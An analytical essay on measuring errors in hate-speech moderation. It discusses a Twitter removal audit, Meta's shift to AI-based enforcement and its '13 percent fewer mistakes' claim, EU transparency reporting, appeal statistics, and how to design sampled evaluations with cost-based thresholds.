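People who put protection first emphasize that hate harms some people more than others. *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media* notes that online harassment and similar harms fall disproportionately on more vulnerable people. These people didn't choose to take part in an argument about their right to live somewhere. Hate can also reduce speech, because people who expect abuse may stop posting, so protecting free expression can also be a reason to remove posts. On this view, a ratio above 100 can be reasonable for a post that might lead to an attack, but it is harder to defend for a sneering meme that few people see. To catch either kind of post, GPT-5.1 would also flag a great many harmless ones.

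People who prioritize free expression often compare removal to punishment. Lammerts and colleagues cite the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If wrongly removing a post is treated as ten times as bad as wrongly leaving one up, a platform would remove a post only if the chance that it was hateful was above 91%. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) describes a related tradition, which holds that people should reduce the harm of hate by answering it rather than by silencing anyone. Those who prioritize expression can also point to evidence that platforms misapply their rules against the groups the rules are meant to protect.

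The comparison with punishment is imperfect, because deleting a meme is less serious than imprisoning someone, and leaving hate up also has victims. Answering hate takes work, which often falls to the people under attack, and the experiments suggest that it usually changes little. But the argument from enforcement is strong wherever mistakes concentrate on counter-speech, because a stricter threshold would protect people from both hate and the loss of their own posts only if the classifier could tell hate from counter-speech.

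Others deny that the two harms belong on one scale. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* uses a survey experiment that treats decisions about posts such as Holocaust denial as moral dilemmas, in which protecting expression conflicts with preventing harm. Someone can accept that description and still think the harms can be weighed. The deeper objection is that the formula uses one person's gain to justify another's loss. Under it, sparing one family can justify silencing 124 neighbours, whether or not any of them owed the family that sacrifice.

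Any threshold lets some hate through and takes some harmless posts down, so it implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody chose one. But that ratio need not be what justifies the decision. A platform could instead set limits, for example that it will never remove more than one in a hundred posts that rebut hate, and then catch as much hate as it can within them. Such a limit also implies a ratio at the margin, but someone who rejects a common scale for the two errors can defend the limit as something the platform owes to the people who answer hate.

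## What do platforms' records show?

A platform that promised to remove no more than one in a hundred rebuttals of hate would have to count the rebuttals it removes, but public records rarely include that count. The most thorough outside audit, of Twitter, measures missed hate far better than wrongful removals, and Meta publishes a precision figure that covers all its rules together.

### What happened to hateful tweets

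Tonneau and colleagues took 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, about a month before Twitter changed owners, and checked five months later which were still online. Their sample covers the same day, languages and countries as HateDay, and it too includes only text. For each of the eight languages and four countries, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a method that favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares.

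Three annotators labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy at the time, and the first author checked every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. The average of 0.29% hateful tweets comes from these labels and amounts to about 225,000 a day across the eight languages. About 11,000 of those threatened or called for violence.

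After five months, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20.4% that had disappeared can't all be credited to Twitter, because the data don't show whether the platform or the author deleted a tweet. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decision, explain the loss of only 8.6%.

Hateful tweets were also only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, depending on which other features of the tweets the researchers took into account. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content, so Twitter was much better at removing some other kinds of content. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and widely shared hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear than others. The sample contained few violent tweets, so the researchers could have missed a modest effort to remove them first.

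Twitter could also have hidden tweets without removing them. If it had consistently hidden violent hate, those tweets should have attracted fewer likes and replies, but they didn't. This is weak evidence, because the researchers counted likes and replies only ten minutes after posting, and Twitter might have hidden a tweet later.

The timing limits the audit in two other ways. The data exclude tweets that Twitter removed within ten minutes, although keyword searches found explicit violations still online after that. Twitter also had a new owner for most of the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the old moderation team, which stayed for roughly the first month, when most enforcement probably happens. Excluding accounts that the new owner reinstated didn't change the estimates. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence about Twitter in 2022, but not about X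 today.

The 80% is not a classifier's false negative rate, because a hateful tweet can stay up when a classifier gave it a low score, when nobody reviewed it, or when a reviewer found it acceptable. The audit also can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because its data don't distinguish harmless tweets that Twitter wrongly removed from those their authors deleted.

### Could Twitter have removed more?

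The researchers ran classifiers on the same tweets to see whether the technology was to blame. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful. But half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%, so they simulated how well triage would work.

In the simulation, a classifier scores every tweet in a language, and the platform ranks the tweets for review by combining that score with engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes. Each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three reviewers judge each tweet, so each added reviewer covers about 267 more tweets a day. The simulation measures the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to the tweets reviewers reach. It uses engagement as a proxy for exposure because the researchers had no data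 on views.

They took the number of reviewers from Twitter's report to the European Union in autumn 2023, the earliest count by language. They assumed that 31% of those reviewers worked on hate, because hate made up that share of the platform's manual decisions in 2024. These reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages, with a meaningful reduction in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Twitter had cut staff by 2023, so it probably had more reviewers when people posted these tweets, and 24.5% may be too low for that day.

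The researchers then estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure and compared it with the largest fines the law allowed. They assumed a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices for languages other than English. The dollar amounts below, for English and for all eight languages, are calculated from Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Tweets reviewed | Yearly cost | Largest possible fine |
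|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue (about $66 million) | 10% of revenue, under the UK's Online Safety Act |
| German | about $21 million | €50 million, under Germany's Network Enforcement Act |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue (about $400 million) | 10% of revenue, under the UK's Online Safety Act |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They call their cost estimates an upper bound, since platforms probably don't have three people judge every post and could use better classifiers than the public ones.

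Other assumptions make the costs look too low. The simulation counts a hateful tweet as dealt with once reviewers reach it, although even the trained annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful. It also doesn't count harmless tweets that reviewers remove by mistake, though someone who reads 100 tweets an hour has only 36 seconds for each.

The simulation's result depends most on how it uses engagement. At $20 an hour, $66 million pays for 3.3 million hours of work. With three reviewers per tweet, that is enough to review about 300,000 tweets a day, or 0.6% of the roughly 51 million English tweets. So few tweets can account for 80% of the exposure only because a small number attract most of the engagement and the simulation has the data to identify them. It uses the same ten minutes of engagement to choose the tweets and to measure how much exposure their removal prevents. A real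 platform would have to use those ten minutes to predict what people will see later, and it would at first miss a tweet that started spreading after an hour.

The comparison with fines shows that Twitter could have afforded more reviewers, but it doesn't show that fines gave Twitter a reason to hire them. A company that expects a one-in-ten chance of a €50 million fine might treat the risk as a cost of €5 million, much less than $21 million. Under the German law, regulators fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting of complaints, and Telegram about €5.1 million for having no proper channel for complaints and no legal agent in Germany. Neither fine was for leaving hate online. The first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules. Hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than hateful tweets in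 the languages of countries without such a law. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty works only if regulators enforce it.

### Meta changes its rules

The Twitter audit compares one policy with what happened to posts under it. Meta has since changed both its policy and its enforcement.

In January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech rules "hateful conduct" and loosened them. According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), the new text no longer mentions offline violence that could result from hate speech, and it allows users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Leaving up a meme that does so was a false negative in 2024, when the rules banned it, but removing the same meme in 2026 would be a false positive. Error rates from before and after the change therefore measure errors against different rules.

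Meta also concentrated its proactive enforcement on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) credits the company's changes with reducing enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. This reduction does not by itself show that Meta judges posts more accurately. If a platform removed 75% fewer posts and the same share of its removals were wrong, its wrongful removals would also fall by 75%. The reduction may still be a real improvement for people who post satire or counter-speech.

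Content moderation seems to have fallen sharply on Instagram in the EU. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication, cites an analysis in which the organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta reduced it by 74% during 2025. That figure covers all kinds of content and can't explain the fall in mistakes in the United States.

People disagree about whether hate increased after Meta eased its moderation. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied threats to US lawmakers and found that racist and gendered abuse had jumped after the change. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both could be right, because abuse of a few hundred politicians could multiply without noticeably changing hateful conduct's share of all views on Facebook. Prevalence also counts only violations, so it leaves out whatever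 the new rules allow.

### Meta replaces reviewers with newer AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply reviewers. It said it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and uses the system only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods.

The announcement, Meta (2026), reports results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for hate speech. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about impersonation of the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. With hate speech, quoting a message can reverse its meaning, a problem that rarely arises with fake celebrity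 accounts.

By June, language models had replaced people for about half of all review requests at Meta, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarized in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

Several prominent mistakes followed in the autumn, during election campaigns. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting the sharing of some of his posts and of mistranslating comments that called his opponent a "future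 prisoner" as "future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. It told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, a guarantee that ordinary users do not have.

Neither dispute was about hate speech or a meme. They are evidence that automated systems can silence people when it matters most to them, but they don't indicate how often a classifier mistakes a rebuttal for an attack. Meta also blamed automation for wrongly taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida, but that explanation doesn't identify the rule involved.

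Complaints about lost accounts are just as hard to connect to hate speech. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that AI is deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that often the only way to appeal is through more AI. Meta's stated policy is that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Some of the increase could come from more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the count doesn't show how many were mistakes.

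Complaints from Meta employees relate more closely to the problem of satire and counter-speech. According to Harrison Dupré, citing the *Guardian*, employees said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. These accounts are worth taking seriously because they come from inside the company, but they concern moderation in general and include no error rates. Employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a system may also notice its failures more than its successes.

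### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" leaves out

In a response that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta said that its new systems found 10% more violations than people did in its latest tests, and that they made, on average, "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content".

Meta's statement does not show whether the systems remove fewer harmless posts. If "mistakes" means only wrongful enforcement, they remove 13% fewer. If it also includes missed violations, the answer depends on how many violations the reviewers found. The table shows two invented tests. In both, human reviewers miss 100 violations and wrongly flag 100 harmless posts, and the AI's results fit Meta's statement.

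| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, reviewers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First test, AI | 110 | 90 | 84 | 174 |
| Second test, reviewers | 800 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Second test, AI | 880 | 20 | 154 | 174 |

The AI wrongly flags 16% fewer harmless posts than the reviewers in the first test and 54% more in the second. The second test is plausible because the reviewers' precision in it is 89%, close to what Meta reports for its removals.

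The 13% is also an average, and Meta didn't break it down by rule. If sexual solicitation accounted for a fifth of the reviewers' mistakes, the 60% reduction that Meta reported in March would by itself lower the total by 12%. The AI could then be no better than people at judging hate speech, or worse, and the average would still be about 13%. The systems could also improve in English and get worse in Arabic, which would fit both Meta's figure and the employees' complaints.

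It is also unclear which posts Meta tested. A random sample of reported posts would include many easy cases and little satire or counter-speech, while a sample of appealed posts would include more of both.

What 13% fewer mistakes amounts to depends on how often the human reviewers are wrong. If they are wrong 20% of the time, the AI is wrong 17.4% of the time, and if they are wrong 2% of the time, it is wrong 1.74% of the time. The reviewers could be contractors making quick decisions or specialists with time to look up context. Meta's description of its testing suggests that the most experienced reviewers decided the right answers, in which case the AI was probably compared with less experienced ones.

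An AI can also make more mistakes in total than people do, even with a lower error rate. If it is wrong 13% less often but makes 20% more decisions, it will make about 4% more mistakes. A single model may also repeat the same mistake on every copy of a difficult meme, whereas different reviewers will often disagree about it.

The figure could still reflect real progress, because human reviewers make many mistakes and newer models may well classify memes more accurately than the old classifiers did. Meta could settle much of this by publishing separate false positive and false negative rates for hateful conduct in each language.

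### What the Oversight Board is doing about it

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, similarly urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They welcomed the new systems' potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers from horrible material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

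In July 2026, the Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, its first evaluation of large language models, covering systems from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines the political speech that models write for users, not their decisions about other people's posts, so its results can't confirm or refute Meta's 13% figure.

The Board has also been taking comments on language models in moderation. In October, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A system that read only the text would detect just a number and a drink. CyberWell is mainly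 worried about such misses, and about people who add a joke or a disclaimer to get hate past moderation. A model that flagged more jokes and disclaimers would catch more of these posts, but it would probably also remove more satire and counter-speech.

The Board is separately reviewing how Meta disables accounts, for the first time, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### What Meta publishes about its own mistakes

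Meta regularly publishes one measure of wrongful removals, the precision of its enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in twelve was wrong. Instagram's figure is up from "more than 87%" in the third quarter of 2025.

This may be because Meta judged posts better, or because it acted on fewer doubtful posts and let more violations through. Telling these apart would require knowing what share of violations Meta missed, which precision doesn't measure.

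Meta also estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Because nearly all posts are harmless, this is almost the same as a false positive rate, and it is far below the 1% to 22% that Herrmann and colleagues measured for three models on benchmark memes. Meta's figure covers all its rules, so the rate for hateful conduct alone must also be below 0.1%. This supports the earlier guess that ordinary posts are much easier to judge than benchmark memes.

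Even so, the number of people affected could be very large. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. A low overall error rate can also hide a very high one for a rare kind of post. If one post in 10,000 were a rebuttal of hate, Meta could remove every rebuttal and add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

The averages can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period.

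The hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers prevalence, how much content Meta acted on, how much of that it found before anyone reported it, and how much people appealed and how much Meta restored. It doesn't cover precision. The share that Meta found first leaves out every hateful post that nobody found, so it can be much higher than recall. If Meta acted on 100 hateful posts, found 95 of them first and missed another 900, that share would be 95% and its recall would be 10%.

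Prevalence is the best of these measures for missed hate, because it comes from a sample of what people saw. But it depends on who labels the sample. Meta has twice attributed apparent increases in nudity partly or wholly to better training of its reviewers. In March 2026, it said that AI would help to measure prevalence in its next reports. If the measuring system makes the same mistakes as the enforcement system, hateful memes that both miss will stay on the platform and won't be counted in the prevalence figures.

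### What European law asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. The European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Platforms must also describe what they use automation for and what safeguards they apply. The largest platforms have to break their accuracy figures down by official EU language, which is one of the details missing from Meta's 13%.

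Platforms long chose their own formats for transparency reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, with a section for automated moderation and indicators of accuracy. The largest platforms report every six months, and their first reports in the new format cover July to December 2025. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) promotes the template as a way to compare platforms and check their reports against the EU's database of moderation decisions.

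Comparing platforms' records is still risky. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) examined eight platforms and found that none had fully followed the reporting instructions. Some problems only involved formatting, but the platforms also seemed to interpret the reporting requirements differently. Such differences are especially serious for error rates, because one platform could divide its mistakes by all automated removals, another could divide them by all the posts its system checked, and a third could count only the mistakes that users successfully appealed. The resulting rates could differ a hundredfold for the same system.

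The number of removals is easier to report but less informative, because it doesn't show how many were mistakes. TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 lists 112 million removals, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. About 1.1 million of those would be wrongful if 1% were mistakes, and about 10 million if TikTok's precision matched Facebook's 91%.

### Why reversals don't measure wrongful removals

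Appeals seem to offer a way around this, because someone looks at the decision again. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparenzbericht*, 2026). eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

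Even when about half of appeals succeed, a platform may misjudge far fewer than half of all posts, and far fewer than half of the posts it removes. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million posts, 2,900 of them hateful, a platform removes 1,800 hateful posts and 200 harmless ones. Users appeal the removal of 52 harmless posts and 48 hateful ones, and every appeal ends with the right decision. Then 52% of appeals succeed, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

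| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 200 / 997,100 | 0.02% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 200 / 2,000 | 10% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 52 / 2,000 | 2.6% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 52 / 100 | 52% |

All four figures describe the same 2,000 removals, but the last two also depend on who appeals. If the platform made appealing easier, and another 240 people who had posted hate appealed and lost, the success rate would fall from 52% to 15%, even though the removals were the same. If the platform made appealing so tedious that only five of the 200 wronged users appealed, it would reverse 0.25% of its removals and look much more accurate than it was.

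People who take a dispute to an outside body are an even more unusual group, since they need to know that the body exists and care enough about the post to use it. A reversal can also mean that the platform wrongly left a post up, not that it wrongly removed one. Similarly, Meta's count of restored posts includes some that it restored because circumstances changed, not because the removal was wrong.

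Reversals are more useful for finding particular mistakes, such as the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's image bank.

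## What evaluation would reveal the costs?

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone complained about. To find out how often a platform removes harmless posts and misses hateful ones, an evaluator has to choose posts without regard to complaints, have people judge them carefully, and compare those judgements with what the platform did.

### Name the action and the threshold

The platform in the first section's example removed some posts and sent others to reviewers. Wrongly removing a post does more harm than wrongly sending it to a reviewer, so each action needs its own error rates. The evaluator should write down the action, the threshold, the model version and the text of the rule before anyone labels a post. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to report whichever threshold gives the best results on the sample.

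The platform also has to save a copy of each sampled post, with its score, when it is posted, because a sample drawn later leaves out posts the platform has already removed. The Twitter audit had this problem on a small scale, since its data began ten minutes after each tweet.

### Draw a random sample

Only a random sample of real posts shows how common hate is and what ordinary harmless posts look like. It has to be large because hateful posts are rare. At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found, 400 hateful posts take about 138,000 random ones (400 / 0.0029). The margin of error for a miss rate *m*, measured on *n* hateful posts, is roughly

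1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) / *n*)

Herrmann and colleagues measured a 17% miss rate for GPT-5.1 on benchmark memes. Estimating a miss rate of that size from 400 hateful posts would give a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points from 100 posts.

The same sample contains more than 137,000 harmless posts, far more than needed to estimate the false positive rate well. The main test set of Hateful Memes has only about 500 harmless memes, so a system that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.6%. (When an evaluator sees no errors in *n* cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.) If 0.29% of posts are hateful and a system catches 83% of them, its false positive rate must be about 0.24% or lower for even half of its flags to be right. A system could therefore flag none of the benchmark's harmless memes and still fail to meet that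 standard.

### Add posts that are more likely to be hateful

Labelling 138,000 posts to find 400 is wasteful. The evaluator can instead label a smaller random sample plus extra posts with high scores, as long as they know each post's chance of selection.

In an invented example, a platform receives a million posts in a day, 2,900 of them hateful, and automatically removes the 4,000 with the highest scores. The evaluator samples 25,000 posts at random, one in 40 of the total, and adds 9,950 more from the two higher score bands.

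| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Each labelled post stands for | Hateful posts found | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 46,000 | 9,200 | 5 | 140 | 700 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 23,750 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 34,950 | | 1,145 | 2,900 |

Multiplying each hateful post found by the number of posts it represents corrects for the weighting. The system missed 900 of 2,900 hateful posts, or 31%. Without this step, the miss rate would appear to be 13% (145 of 1,145), and the prevalence would appear to be 3.3%, which is eleven times too high.

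The margin of error for the miss rate is about 5 points. A purely random sample would need about 120,000 posts to match that, so the weighting reduces labelling by about 70%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the five hateful posts in the lowest band, each of which represents 40 posts. If the readers had found eight there, the estimated miss rate would have been 34%. Leaving that band out would be worse, because it contains the hateful posts that the classifier is most confident are harmless.

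Pinterest already samples this way to measure prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score, and the system divides by that chance when it estimates prevalence. In three unnamed policy areas, sampling with the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

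This reduces labeling by less than those multiples suggest, because the extra violations count for less once the estimate corrects for the weighted sampling. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the risk score made the range of uncertainty 46% narrower, about the same improvement as labeling 3.4 times as many posts. When they relied on the score more heavily, by raising it to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the range became almost three times as wide because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. A bad risk score also widened the range but didn't bias the estimate.

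### Give several readers the context

Readers should see what a user would have seen, including the text above the meme and the post it replies to. They shouldn't see the classifier's score, which could sway them. Information about the author is harder to decide on, since it can clarify a joke or trigger a prejudice. Readers could judge each post once without the author's profile and once with it, and the evaluator could report how often their judgment changed.

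One reader per post isn't enough. *Venire* cites a study in which Reddit moderators disagreed about 23% of comments. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) cites a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 people per item, so that the majority view is statistically meaningful. Most posts are easy to judge and don't need that many readers, so three people could judge every post and nine more could judge only those on which the first three split. If they split on a tenth of the sample, the extra readers would add 30% to the work.

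Tonneau and colleagues used a simple check for careless labelling. They hid four examples with known labels, two of them hateful, in each batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed any had to redo the batch. This detects inattention, but an annotator can pass every check and still misread satire.

The evaluator should publish how the votes split as well as the majority's answer. Gordon and colleagues' work on toxic comments showed how much disagreement a majority label can hide. Removing a meme that all twelve readers find harmless is a clearer mistake than removing one that only seven find harmless.

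### Report false positives by type

The basic results are the miss rate, the false positive rate, and precision when the share of hateful posts matches the platform's. None of these shows whose harmless posts are wrongly removed. To measure that, annotators need to mark whether each harmless post is satire, counter-speech, news reporting about hate, or a use of a reclaimed slur, and the evaluator needs to report a false positive rate for each type.

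These posts are rare too. Suppose that one post in 1,000 is a rebuttal of hate. To show that a system removes fewer than 1% of rebuttals, an evaluator would need about 300 rebuttals with none removed, which means labeling about 300,000 random posts. Showing that a system is bad takes far fewer labels, since a few dozen rebuttals will reveal the problem if it removes 30% of them. Functional tests such as HateCheck and Bhaskar and colleagues' FBHM can suggest which types of post to look for first.

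Several readers from the group concerned need to judge uses of reclaimed slurs, because attitudes to these words differ within a community, according to the full title of *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

Each language needs its own sample, and eight samples the size of the one above would total about 280,000 posts. Splitting each sample further by target group leaves few posts in each category, so an evaluator may have to pool several rounds before comparing, for example, rebuttals of hate against Muslims with rebuttals of hate against women.

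### Weight misses by views and severity

A miss rate gives a hateful post that nobody saw the same weight as one that 40,000 people saw. In Tonneau and colleagues' random sample, two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, and the 11% with the most engagement accounted for 80% of the total. A system that missed only that 11% would therefore leave up tweets with four times as much engagement as a system that missed only the other 89%.

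The number of views that missed hateful posts received is easier to interpret than their share of all hateful views. A removed post stops collecting views, so the share would look high for a system that removes posts quickly. Because a few posts account for most of the views that missed posts receive, the evaluator should also sample some posts in proportion to their views. Tonneau and colleagues needed a random sample as well as their engagement-weighted one, because a tweet with no engagement could not enter the weighted sample.

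For severity, readers can separate threats and calls for violence from other hate. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on this distinction (a kappa of 0.65), but found only 60 violent tweets in a random sample of 240,000. With so few, the audit could reliably detect a difference in removal rates between violent and other hate only if it was at least about 15 percentage points. A platform that wants to know whether it catches threats will have to search for them using a risk score built for threats.

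### Audit removals at random, and repeat

Classifiers, reviewers and image banks like the one that took down the Colombian police cartoon all remove posts. The evaluator should draw a random sample of removals from each route, whether or not anyone appealed. A sample of about 2,000 is enough to measure precision to within roughly two points, even if the platform removes millions of posts. It also makes sense to sample the banked images themselves, because one bad entry can remove thousands of copies.

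A single evaluation goes out of date when the platform changes a threshold or a new event brings new memes. Pinterest's daily measurements, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day depending on the policy, can detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. Two samples of the size in the invented example would be less sensitive, and a difference of less than about 7 points in their miss rates could easily be chance.

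Some changes between rounds will come from the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily swings come less from sampling error than from the quality of decisions and the mix of topics. Having new readers relabel some posts from the previous round would show whether a change came from the system or only from the readers.

### Compare systems at the costs people accept

To turn these error rates into a choice, the previous sections' cost formula needs a ratio between the costs of the two errors, and people disagree about that ratio. Two kinds of graph show the result for every ratio at once. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains both.

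A decision curve shows net benefit, a measure from medicine. In moderation terms,

net benefit = (hateful posts removed − harmless posts removed × *w*) / all posts

where *w* is the cost of a wrongful removal divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss is five times as bad, *w* is 1/5. Decision curves put the best threshold for each ratio, here 1/6, along the bottom of the graph.

For GPT-5.1 on the 407 test memes, net benefit at this ratio is (118 − 58/5) / 407, or 0.26, equivalent to catching 26 hateful memes per 100 memes tested without removing any harmless ones. With the same error rates on a million posts of which 0.29% are hateful, it is (2,407 − 219,362/5) / 1,000,000, or about −0.04. Removing nothing always has a net benefit of 0, so it is the better choice here, as it was under the cost formula. The invented system in the sampling example scores 0.0016 out of a maximum of 0.0029, which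 is the prevalence.

Repeating the calculation for every ratio gives a curve. A reader who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm can look only at the point for that ratio.

Cost curves show expected cost instead, so lower is better. One form assumes the best possible threshold at each ratio, which is optimistic. Another, the Brier curve, assumes the platform treats the scores as probabilities and sets its threshold accordingly. The gap between the two curves shows how much the platform would lower its expected cost by recalibrating the scores without changing the model.

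At any given ratio, net benefit and the Brier curve favour the same model. Averaging either measure over different ratios requires care, because the scale changes with the ratio.

Researchers seldom report measures that suit a decision like this. Flores and colleagues argue that the Brier score suits the usual situation, where each case can be decided separately and the exact threshold is uncertain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to survey 2,610 conference papers and found that fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

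The ordinary Brier score averages over every possible cost ratio, including unrealistic ones, so Flores and colleagues derive a version limited to a plausible range. If a platform's users and critics consider a miss 5 to 50 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the score would cover thresholds from 2% to 17%.

### Decide which posts people should see

An evaluation should also cover the posts that a system hands to reviewers. If these are the posts that score between two thresholds, as in the first section's example, someone has to set both thresholds. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), there is plenty of theory about when to defer to people, but practical guidance on how to do it is still needed.

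Decision thresholds can be set from the costs of errors and review. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) compares the expected costs of leaving a post up, removing it and sending it to a person, and chooses the action with the lowest. Suppose wrongly removing a post costs 1, leaving a hateful post up costs 5 and a review costs 0.25. If a post has probability *p* of being hateful, the expected cost is 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it, so review has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 5% and 75%.

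This assumes that reviewers are always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper about environmental AI, adds the expected cost of their mistakes. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the range shrinks to 8–46%. Above 46%, review no longer improves on automatic removal by enough to justify its cost.

The same paper shows that when reviewers can take only a fixed number of posts, the best policy is to send them those with the largest expected saving. When posts wait in a queue, the cost of handing over one more depends on how busy the reviewers are, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from a waiting post as proportional to the views it gathers, which nobody can predict perfectly.

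Cost rules can mishandle satire because a model can be confident about a post that people disagree about. Yadav, who works at Google, tested an inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 comments. It gave a score of 0.96 to a sarcastic comment that 59% of people called toxic. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments people disagreed about most (an AUROC of 0.46). Asking the model separate questions about insults, threats and other features, then counting the borderline answers, worked much better (0.75). But the model's ordinary confidence worked better for reducing costs. The counting method's advantage in identifying disagreement was also much smaller on a subset of 435 comments (0.61 against 0.56), and specialist toxicity models didn't benefit from it.

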